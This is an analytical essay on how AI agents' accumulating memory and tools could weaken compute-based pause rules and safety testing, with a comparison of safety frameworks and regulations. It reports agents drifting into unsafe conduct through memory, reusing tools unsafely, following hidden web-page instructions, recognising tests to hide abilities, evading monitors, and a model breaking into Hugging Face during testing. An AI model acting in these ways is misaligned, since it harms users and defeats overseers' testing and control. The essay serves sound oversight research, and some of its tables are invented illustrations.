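Suppose the lie-detection team's model has 100 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. The team fine-tunes it every night on 10 million tokens from that day's records, which is what a thousand agents would produce if each wrote 10,000 tokens. A model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token, and training needs about 4 more to calculate how the weights should change. Over 180 days, the total is

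6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁷ tokens × 180 days ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about a ninth of the 10²² FLOP at which Article IV requires a report. The team could continue for four and a half years before reaching that threshold, and for about 46 years before reaching the 10²³ FLOP above which post-training is banned.

The total compute depends on how many times the model trains on the same records. Ferraz and colleagues trained for 10 passes on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld. Ten passes would bring the team's total to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, just over the reporting threshold, and thirty would bring it to 3.2 × 10²², less than a third of the banned amount. Training an adapter would reduce the compute by about a third, because it skips the calculations for changing the main weights.

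A commercial product could reach the limits much sooner. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Cursor trained it on one billion tokens every five hours, each cycle would use 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Its total would pass 10²² FLOP after about 11 days and 10²³ after three and a half months. This is only an illustration, because Jackson and colleagues describe an earlier version of Composer and don't give the exact number of training tokens.

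However, these totals may not be what counts, because neither Article II nor Article IV specifies whether a series of updates is one training run or many. If each update is a separate run, the team's nightly runs count as 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each and Cursor's cycles as 1.9 × 10²⁰ each, and both could continue indefinitely without a report. If the updates count together, Cursor would have to stop within four months. Counting all the training that a model and its earlier versions have received would close this gap.

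Enforcement would be difficult even then. At the optimistic speed used earlier for 16 H100 chips, the team's nightly update would take about six minutes. The draft treaty allows a cluster of that size outside declared facilities. Full training of a model this large might need more memory than the chips have, but training an adapter would need less. The argument that inspectors can detect training applies mainly to large runs, and small updates may be nearly as easy to hide as notes.

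The draft restricts research into continual learning more tightly than its use. A team that follows a known recipe for fine-tuning is not doing restricted research. But the website version of Article VIII covers improvements to post-training methods and to ways of choosing or generating training data, so a technique like Cortex would fall under it however little computation it used. Officials would then decide whether to monitor the research or ban it.

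Suppose the team's agents noticed that each night's training was erasing older lessons, and developed a better way to choose which records to train on. They would be doing restricted research, even though the training itself was too small to report.

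## Whether safety tests stay valid as an agent's memory grows

The laboratory running the lie-detection project would test its agents for dangerous abilities and bad conduct before letting them start. The model's store is empty during those tests, but by day 180 the same model has six months of skill files and logs to read. In terms of the earlier formula for an agent's behaviour, the laboratory measured π(a | s, M) with the M of day 1 and now relies on that result for a different M.

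By then the agents may have gained an ability they lacked in the tests, such as finding a gap in the monitoring of their own data centre. Their conduct may also have changed in ways that require no new ability, such as reporting results without checking them. Both kinds of change would matter for Plan A, because its safety case assumes that the AIs stay near a known level of ability while other AIs monitor them.

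Underestimating a model can also lead a developer to leave out safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A laboratory could make a similar mistake if it trusts six-month-old tests of an agent whose memory has grown since.

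### What developers promise about repeating tests

Many large AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine include commitments on when or how often to test. Seven cover *elicitation*, drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools, a suitable harness and sometimes fine-tuning.

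Accumulation resembles better elicitation because both improve results without changing the model's weights. A former Anthropic rule, introduced in October 2024, would have covered it. The rule required the company to repeat its full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines training computation with better algorithms) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation gains. Anthropic counted these gains in calendar months because it could not measure them directly. The lie-detection team would have reached the six-month limit at about day 180, regardless of what its agents had written.

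The interval between tests was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) writes in its notes on the policy's history that one round of tests finished three days late, and that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed elicitation. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though the company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Parties to a hold would face the same trade-off, because frequent tests would detect growth sooner but might be less thorough.

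The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and follows a complete rewrite in February, no longer includes the six-month trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, as well as internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. These internal models include any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, a category that would probably include the lie-detection agents.

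Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. This rule compares one model with another, so it is unclear whether it could apply to an already analysed model that became riskier only because its memory had grown. The policy does not list better tools or memory as reasons for an extra analysis.

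A hold could also weaken the policy's threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. Because a hold deliberately slows progress, agents could use their accumulated tools, memory and knowledge bases to speed up research considerably without meeting the second condition.

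OpenAI's rules come closer to covering whole systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in which the company treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, including internal agents that substantially advance the frontier and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. A store might meet either description after six months, but it grows by a few files a day, so there is no obvious point at which it becomes an updated deployment.

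In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities, or if the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk. Every six months it also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, but for an agent with a growing store, someone would have to test the current system to know that.

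According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. One reason was that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, concludes that Astra does meet the threshold, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI therefore already judges at least one dangerous ability by what a model can do with tools. However, some of its newer safety work is tied to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a hold stopped such runs, nothing would trigger that requirement.

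Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires a new risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company tests models with scaffolding that approximates the systems people are likely to build with them. This is sensible, but the tests can't include notes that agents write months later. Microsoft has the most direct rule on tools. It runs a preliminary assessment at least every six months of progress in "post-training capability enhancements, including fine-tuning and tooling".

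| Framework | What leads to another test or review | Would a growing store lead to one? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of elicitation gains | Yes, after six months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, and extra analyses for riskier models | Through the regular reports, but perhaps not between them |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | New or updated deployments that might reach a threshold | If the company counts the grown system as updated |
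| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Material changes in capability or risk, and a six-monthly decision | If the company notices a material change |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Later versions with new capabilities or better performance | Unclear, because the model version stays the same |
| Microsoft | Preliminary assessment at least every six months | Yes |

Public rules also schedule checks partly by time. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must run lighter tests at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power used at inference or what a model has access to. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement would apply to a project that never releases anything to the public, but it is weaker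 than a duty to repeat tests.

Rules that require retesting on fixed dates suit a hold best. Most other rules require retesting only after a new model, a training run or a release, and a hold prevents many of these events while agents' memory, tools and knowledge bases keep growing.

### Evidence that memory changes conduct

Repeated feedback can gradually move self-improving agents away from the behaviour their developers intended, which Shao and colleagues (2025) named *misevolution*. It can happen without anyone attacking the agent or giving it a harmful goal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for misevolution through memory and through tools in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

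The memory experiment had 40 cases, divided among sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent was given a list of past experiences, including its actions and the feedback on them, and then a new request. A customer-service agent might see in its memory that refunds had received good feedback, and offer one it had no authority to give. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each response was safe. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across the 11 models.

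| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

With memory, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field. Drift is therefore not inevitable, although newer, stronger models may behave differently.

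The effect of the reminder, an instruction to act safely, varied by model and task. It cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. It raised the rate in sales from 80% to 100% for both Kimi-K2 and Seed-OSS-36B.

These percentages are not reliable forecasts. Each model faced only ten cases per field, so one response moves a result by 10 points. Liu, Yu and colleagues also designed the cases and their lists of experiences, so the experiment shows how models react to a memory in which a shortcut has succeeded, but not how often ordinary work would produce such a memory. It also doesn't show whether conduct gets steadily worse as memory grows, because it compared only agents with and without memory.

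The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The agent wrote and saved a tool for the first task, then received a similar but more sensitive task, along with up to three saved tools found by a search. For instance, a script that shares a folder of public documents could do harm if an agent reused it on medical records. The agent reused a tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of second tasks, depending on the model. The reported rate before self-improvement was 0% for every model, but this is a weak baseline because an agent without saved tools has none to reuse.

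Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases, despite its perfect record in the memory experiment. A laboratory that tests only how its agents respond to notes may miss unsafe reuse of scripts. Safety reminders again gave mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of unsafe reuse fell from 56% to 16%, Claude's stayed at 40%, and Kimi-K2's rose from 40% to 52%.

Agents can also add other people's code to their stores. In 371 further cases, Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents search for public code repositories. These contained hidden malicious code, which the agents failed to refuse 82% to 95% of the time. A reminder to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe helped some models much more here. Claude's failure rate fell from 86% to 3% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 95% to 3%, but Kimi-K2's barely changed.

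The same report describes an experiment in which agents' conduct didn't get worse. Agents using the OpenClaw harness spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They could edit their own files, including SOUL, which holds an agent's core instructions. The researchers gave four models the SOUL file that one MiniMax-M2.1 agent had rewritten. They tested each model before and after the change on 30 web pages with hidden instructions, such as an order to hand over a password.

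All four models resisted better with the rewritten file, but the size of the improvement varied. Qwen3-32B, the weakest, followed the hidden instructions on 33% of pages instead of 53%, while Qwen3-235B improved by a single page. This is probably because the agents had been reading Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. But the test covered only one file from one agent, and it measured resistance to outside attacks, not whether agents avoid shortcuts that have worked before.

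These experiments suggest that a memory store's content and the feedback that shaped it matter more than its size. If a lie-detection team rewarded agents for high detection scores, the agents would have reason to save any method that produced them, including careless ones. Later agents would have better examples to follow if the laboratory also recorded when a check had exposed a false result.

### Auditing and wiping a store

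As argued earlier, people can read and delete a store, so they can also undo the drift it causes. If the laboratory disconnects the store, the results of the tests it ran on day 1 will apply to the agents again.

Wiping an agent's memory works, but it restores the model's original behavior, including its faults. The models in the sales experiment still gave unsafe responses 48% of the time with no memory. A full wipe also destroys useful work, so a laboratory would be reluctant to order one on weak evidence. Restoring the memory from an earlier date would lose less, if the laboratory had kept copies and knew when the trouble began.

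Harmful memories are hard for auditors to catch, partly because they need not contain a false or suspicious entry. For example, an agent may read several accurate records of customers who were pleased with a refund and conclude that it should offer refunds freely. An auditor who checked each record for accuracy would approve all of them.

It can also be hard to find everything an agent has saved. In the Moltbook experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that agents kept what they learned in six forms: their context, new text files, logs, changes to Python code, skill files and the SOUL file. They warn that this makes monitoring and auditing much more complex. Someone who deleted only the notes folder would leave the altered code and core instructions in place. The researchers tested only changes to the SOUL file, because results from the other formats were hard to reproduce.

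None of these experiments measured how many harmful entries an auditor would catch. A laboratory could estimate this by planting harmful entries in a copy of the store. If reviewers found 80 of 100 planted entries, they would probably catch between about 71% and 87% of similar ones. They might catch fewer of the harmful entries that agents write by accident, because those may be less obvious than invented ones. Even after a good audit, the laboratory would have to test the agents with the remaining entries.

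### A test that compares stores

The most direct way to measure accumulation is to give the same model the same tasks with different stores. On day 180, the laboratory would set up three groups of agents: one with an empty store, one with a copy of the store from day 90, and one with the current store. All three would use the same weights and harness, and none would have seen the tasks before. This experiment measures what the agents can do and how they behave now, whereas the earlier one for estimating φ measures how fast they add knowledge.

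Each agent should have the same computing budget for a task, including the tokens it uses to search and read the store. Otherwise the agents with notes would get more computing power. Agents with an empty store could use the tokens they save for extra reasoning or another attempt. The laboratory should repeat the comparison with a larger budget, because a store that saves time might help a lot on a small budget but very little on a large one.

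The stores should be read-only while the test runs, so that lessons from one task don't help with the next. The laboratory should also delete everything the agents write during the test, or the answers could end up in the working store and spoil later tests.

Suppose the results were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Empty store | Day 90 store | Day 180 store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on AI research tasks like the team's own | 30% | 48% | 55% |
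| Success on other AI research tasks | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Unsafe actions in tests of conduct | 2% | 3% | 11% |

Comparing the current store with an empty one shows that accumulation raised success by 25 points on familiar kinds of research and 5 points on the rest. Comparing the day 90 and day 180 stores shows that the gain on familiar research seems to be slowing, from 18 points in the first three months to 7 in the next three. An inspector who looked only at ability would have found these results reassuring, but most of the change in conduct came after day 90.

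The laboratory could then search for the cause among the files that agents had added or changed since day 90. It could remove half of them, repeat the conduct tests, and continue the search in whichever half made the difference. With 400 files, this would take about nine rounds if one file caused the problem. It would take longer if several files caused it together, as the refund records might.

Test answers in the store would make the gain look too large, much as the bug from day 12 inflated a detector's score. Searching the store for each task's wording would catch direct copies, but it could miss a solution that an agent had paraphrased or a saved script that produces one. It is safer to write new tasks after copying the stores and to keep those tasks from the agents until the test.

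A high score on tasks that are too similar to past work is a fair measure of how fast the team can continue its own project, but little evidence of its general ability. Completely unfamiliar tasks could miss a large gain in the one field where the agents have been working. The test should therefore include both and score them separately, as in the table. It should also cover dangerous abilities that nobody asked the agents to practise, such as evading a monitor.

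Scripts in the old store may also have gone out of date, which would make the recent gain look larger than it is. Running the day 90 store a second time, with software from day 90, would show how much of the difference comes from outdated scripts. A test environment without the laboratory's usual data and computing cluster could also break the current scripts and make the whole store seem less useful than it is.

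Chance can cause large differences between test results. With 200 tasks per store, a rise from 50% to 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way if the results are independent. With 800 tasks, the margin is about 5 points. Using the same tasks for every store usually narrows it, and repeated runs also help. Detecting rare misconduct requires even more tests. If agents complete 300 conduct tests without an unsafe action, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A thousand agents that each face one such situation a day could still take up to ten unsafe actions daily at that rate.

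The store might also help agents recognise that they are being tested. After months of regular tests, it could contain notes on how the laboratory words its test tasks or which files exist only in test environments. An agent that read them might behave unusually well or hide what it can do. The laboratory can search for such notes and rerun the test without them, but it should also compare the results with how the agents behave in ordinary work.

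## Rules that could govern accumulated tools and memory

A laboratory that retests its agents on day 180 of a hold may find them more capable, or less careful, than on day 1. What it must do next depends on the rules of the hold. Regulators in Europe and the United States already have rules for AI products that keep changing after approval. Parts of these rules would carry over to a hold, although regulators did not write them for that purpose.

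### Existing law on AI systems that change

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The provider of such a system must first complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. After a *substantial modification*, the system counts as new and needs another assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a change as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

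The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Recital 128, in the European Commission's online copy, says these systems automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. Changes from such learning do not count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and assessed them at the start. The recital does not mention model weights, so the exception could plausibly cover an agent that learns by writing skill files.

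Suppose an agent ranks applicants for shop jobs, and its provider declared at the start that the agent would save notes on unfamiliar CV formats and set limits on what those notes could change. The growing collection of notes would then probably need no new assessment. If the agent saved a tool for judging applicants' video recordings, a new assessment would probably be needed, because nobody had assessed that function. CERRE includes a similar addition in its example of a likely substantial modification. It also suggests that official guidance should cover system-level changes, including new tools, data sources, scaffolding and prompts that unlock new capabilities.

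Growth in a store can therefore count as a substantial modification under the Act, but only if the system is high-risk. The lie-detection team would probably fall outside these rules, since the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, but CERRE noted in June that they had not yet formally adopted the change.

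A hold could borrow the idea of approving a range of changes in advance. However, CERRE points out that providers choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A laboratory could declare that its agents may save anything useful, and every later change would then count as planned. To prevent this, inspectors would have to approve the range as well as the starting system.

For general-purpose models, the Commission uses a measure that doesn't count stores. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company's duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

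According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third threshold is a proxy for such a change. If a company can't find out how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. Writing a skill file uses no training computation, so a store would never reach this threshold. Even the nightly fine-tuning in the earlier example would take about 1,500 years to reach it. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer because, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, anything that developer later does to its own model is part of the same model's life cycle.

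The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for much more detail. A company that makes an AI medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) with its application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should list the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The current version of the guidance, from 2025, keeps these three parts.

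A growing store would count as a change that needs approval if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Whether a plan could cover that change depends on how freely the agent may write to the store. The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, and it suggests clear boundaries for automatic updates. A plan might cover a device that stores each hospital's scanner settings, because plans can allow for differences between sites. It almost certainly could not cover an agent that saves whatever it finds useful, because nobody could list the changes beforehand.

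The FDA also has a safeguard against gradual drift. Many companies get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its new device with the version from before those changes. It can use the changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

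The guidance covers AI devices broadly. The FDA is still working out how to treat generative AI, and it published a discussion paper on this in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the paper lists retrieval strategies, prompts and orchestration logic among the things that can change a device over time. The discussion paper is not yet even draft guidance, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), but some of its 26 questions concern agents. It had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

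The society's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research that found most manufacturers of AI devices did not use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) from 2023 to 2025. If companies with a fixed product and a known purpose rarely plan their changes in this way, a research laboratory would probably find it even harder to do so.

### The limits of rules based on training compute

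The Commission's one-third threshold is one of many based on the assumption that capability comes mainly from training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every major law or draft law on frontier AI depended on this assumption. He noted that governments liked it because large training runs are easy to detect, and because focusing on them lets regulators roughly predict what new models will be able to do and leave ordinary users alone.

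Like Ord, he objects that such rules miss capability from other sources, such as longer reasoning. The EU AI Act is less rigid than its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold suggests, because the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. But Caputo expects officials with limited staff to rely on the threshold, since it gives them a definite list of models to examine. He also notes that the Act's rules for general-purpose AI cover "models", although systems and agents may become the greater source of risk.

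In January 2025, after reports that companies were getting smaller gains from larger pre-training runs, Caputo asked what would happen if pre-training reached a ceiling while progress continued by other means. A hold would create that ceiling by law, so his analysis would apply even if larger runs still worked well. He predicted that more companies would catch up with the leaders, partly because chips would be easier to get, and that all of them would look for gains outside pre-training.

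During a hold, the number of organisations with a permitted model and a growing store could therefore rise every year. Caputo suggests that regulators who can't cover every company should monitor the sources of progress instead. Inspectors could, for example, test a widely shared collection of skills once, before hundreds of laboratories adopt it. They would still miss what each laboratory's agents had written for themselves.

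### Seven possible rules

The table lists seven rules for a hold. The ones marked "illustrative" are examples for comparison and do not come from a published proposal.

| Rule | What it prevents | Who could verify it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on stores | Nothing beyond what limits on training prevent | Nobody has to check the store | MIRI's draft treaty, in effect |
| Limit on size or age | Very large or long-lived stores | Inspectors with the files and their version history | Illustrative |
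| Periodic reset | Gains and drift that take longer than one period to develop | Inspectors can watch the deletion but can't rule out a hidden copy | Illustrative |
| Human review before agents keep a skill | Entries that a reviewer recognises as false or dangerous | Inspectors who recheck a sample of approved entries | Illustrative |
| Separate stores for separate fields | Agents combining skills from different fields | Inspectors with records of which agent read which file | Illustrative |
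| No weight updates, but retrieval allowed | Lasting changes that people can't read | Inspectors with fingerprints of every file of trained numbers | A stricter form of MIRI's draft |
| Tests at intervals, with rollback | Staying above a limit for much longer than one interval | Inspectors who run their own tests on a copy of the store | Adapted from CERRE's periodic reassessment |

If the rules set no limit on accumulated tools and memory, laboratories have no such limit to evade or to directly slow their research. But parties that want to keep a safe breakout time would have to permit only a weaker model at the start, to allow for the capability gains from everything its agents might write.

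A size limit would be easy to get around. In the experiment by Mi and colleagues, stored procedures took up less than a hundredth of the space of raw records. The lie-detection team could meet a tight limit by condensing its logs into procedures. It would keep most of its working methods but lose the original records, which auditors need to find out where a bad lesson came from. An age limit would also be easy to get around, because an agent can rewrite an old note and save it as a new one. If the laboratory did obey the age limit, it would lose accurate notes about the frozen model along with outdated ones.

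Resets are harder to evade by rewriting, but agents and employees can still preserve lessons in whatever the rule exempts. Agents might put advice in the comments of a published program, or an employee might write a handbook from memory. A rule with no exemptions would prevent this, but the laboratory would also have to delete its findings and lose the research that the hold was meant to make time for.

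Human review could improve a store as well as make it safer, but the number of entries makes review difficult. If each of a thousand agents proposed one entry a day and a reviewer needed 10 minutes for each, the team would need about 21 full-time reviewers. At the same rate, a billion agents would require about 21 million reviewers. A laboratory could reduce the load by reviewing only skills that the whole team shares, but agents would have a reason to keep more in their private notes. Reviewers could also approve several accurate entries that together teach a bad habit, like the refund records in the customer-service experiment.

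Separating stores by field would stop an agent with a store of hacking tools from drawing on notes about persuasion. It might also make retrieval more accurate. But the boundaries are hard to draw in alignment research, where notes on detecting lies are also useful for lying. Agents in different fields could still pass lessons to one another through shared reports. Researchers would also miss connections between fields, such as a statistical check from one project that would have exposed an error in another.

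Testing each store alone would not be enough either. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the rating to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarm levels. A routine update to the first system can make it more accurate but make the other two less reliable, even though nobody has changed them. Separate teams of agents that use one another's results could affect each other in the same way.

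A ban on all weight updates would go further than MIRI's draft, which allows small ones. It would close the gap that allows nightly fine-tuning, as long as it also covered adapters, trained prompt vectors and large retrievers. A laboratory could still train secretly on a small cluster. The ban would also need exceptions for the lie-detection team, which studies other, smaller models and may need to retrain them, and for testers, who sometimes fine-tune a copy of a model to find out what it can do.

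Periodic testing is the only one of these rules that directly measures effective capability. A laboratory could cheat by removing its best notes before a test and restoring them afterwards. Inspectors could make this harder by copying the note store on a day they choose and comparing the copy with the files that agents had recently read in ordinary work. The drawbacks are that testing takes time and a rollback deletes notes.

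### A 30-day reset and quarterly tests in practice

Suppose the lie-detection team has to delete its whole store every 30 days, including the code library. People may keep the finished reports, but the agents can't read them.

The note about the bug from day 12 disappears on day 30. In the second month an agent may make the same mistake and report another perfect score. If nobody catches the error this time, the false result could end up in a finished report. The agents also have to rewrite the library every month, which takes time and gives them new chances to introduce bugs.

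The invented test results from the previous section give a rough idea of the loss. On tasks like the team's own, agents succeeded 30% of the time with an empty store, 48% with the store from day 90 and 55% with the store from day 180. If they reached 40% by day 30 and success rose steadily between these points, the average over six months would be about 46% without resets and 35% with them. With resets, the team would therefore complete about a quarter fewer tasks for the same number of attempts.

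In return, the reset prevents slow drift even if nobody notices it. The share of unsafe actions in those results rose from 2% to 3% by day 90 and to 11% by day 180. If the store were never more than 30 days old, the share might stay close to 2%. But if the team drifted because it rewarded high detection scores, every new store would begin to drift for the same reason. The reset also wouldn't remove a dangerous script until the end of the month, so an agent that found a way around the monitor on day 5 could use it for 25 days.

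With quarterly tests, the team keeps its store and inspectors test it on days 90 and 180. Suppose the hold limits agents to a 60% success rate on AI research tasks and a 5% rate of unsafe actions. On day 90 the agents are within both limits. On day 180 their success rate is 55%, which is allowed, but their rate of unsafe actions is 11%, so the laboratory goes back to the day 90 store. The success rate falls to 48%, which is 18 points higher than with an empty store, and the rate of unsafe actions returns to 3%.

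The main weakness is delay, because if the agents' conduct changed on day 95, nobody would find out until the second test 85 days later. If a thousand agents each face one relevant situation a day, a rise in the rate of unsafe actions from 3% to 11% means 80 more a day, or 6,800 over the 85 days. The team would also have to recheck its findings from that period, because careless agents may have produced them. And it would lose three months of notes unless it could isolate the harmful files and restore the rest.

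Quarterly tests need fixed limits, because small increases can add up. If a rollback were required only when the rate of unsafe actions had risen by more than 5 points since the last test, a store that added 4 points every quarter would add 16 in a year without triggering a rollback. For the same problem in EU law, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it says regulators should weigh this against the extra burden on companies. The FDA's practice of comparing a new device with the version from before any planned changes has a similar effect.

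On these numbers, quarterly tests suit the project better, because the team keeps most of its gains and may learn what went wrong. A shorter monthly test of conduct alone would reduce the delay. Resets make more sense if the tests are unreliable, for instance because the agents have learned to recognise them, or if a test fails and nobody can find the cause.

### Copied files and metered chips

A reset or rollback achieves little if someone has kept a copy of the store, and a store is very easy to copy. A limit on outgoing data that protected a model's weights fairly well would hardly protect the store, because the store is so much smaller. Suppose the team has 500 skill files of 10 kilobytes each, or 5 megabytes in total. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the site limited all outgoing data to one megabit per second, sending the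 weights would take more than nine days, while sending the skill files would take 40 seconds.

Caputo discusses similar measures for sensitive training data. A government or private body could hold the data, give access only to vetted researchers, and track copies so that it could identify whoever leaked one. A laboratory could trace leaks from its own store in a similar way, by planting a different harmless detail in each copy. However, an agent can remove the detail by rewording a skill file in seconds, so this would catch only thieves who hadn't reworded the files.

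Caputo doubts that governments could restrict ideas about AI for long. They have restricted nuclear secrets, but he thinks a similar regime for AI would hold back useful research and invite abuse. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, within months of o1. People outside a laboratory might likewise work out its agents' methods from the published results, without stealing any files. A ban on copying could still delay them, and the delay would matter more in a one-year hold than in a ten-year one.

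A stolen store is of little use without a capable model and chips to run it on, and chips are much easier to track than text. Caputo proposes that cloud companies measure how much computation each customer uses to run a model, and report any customer who uses more than it took to train the model, except trusted parties. He acknowledges that this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs. It could also fail if a dangerous ability needed little computation.

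The lie-detection team illustrates that second problem. Suppose each of its thousand agents reads and writes a million tokens a day, using a model that has 100 billion active parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The team would use about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day and reach Caputo's threshold in about 137 years. A billion such agents would reach it in a little over an hour, whether they were doing alignment research or processing invoices. A small team with a powerful store would therefore stay below the threshold, while almost everything under Plan A would exceed it.

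Small clusters are another gap. At the optimistic speed used earlier, 16 H100 chips could process nearly 7 billion tokens a day with this model, if it fitted in their memory. That is about seven times what the thousand agents need. Someone with a copied store and a copy of the model could run a team like this one on a cluster that MIRI's draft doesn't require anyone to declare, and no meter would record it.

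Metering can still show who is able to run millions of agents, and a government could cut off a large data centre that used a forbidden store, but it can't keep every leaked store out of use. A few entries, such as a working method for evading monitors, would be dangerous no matter who had them. The laboratory would do better to find these entries early, keep them away from ordinary agents, and let as few people as possible read them.
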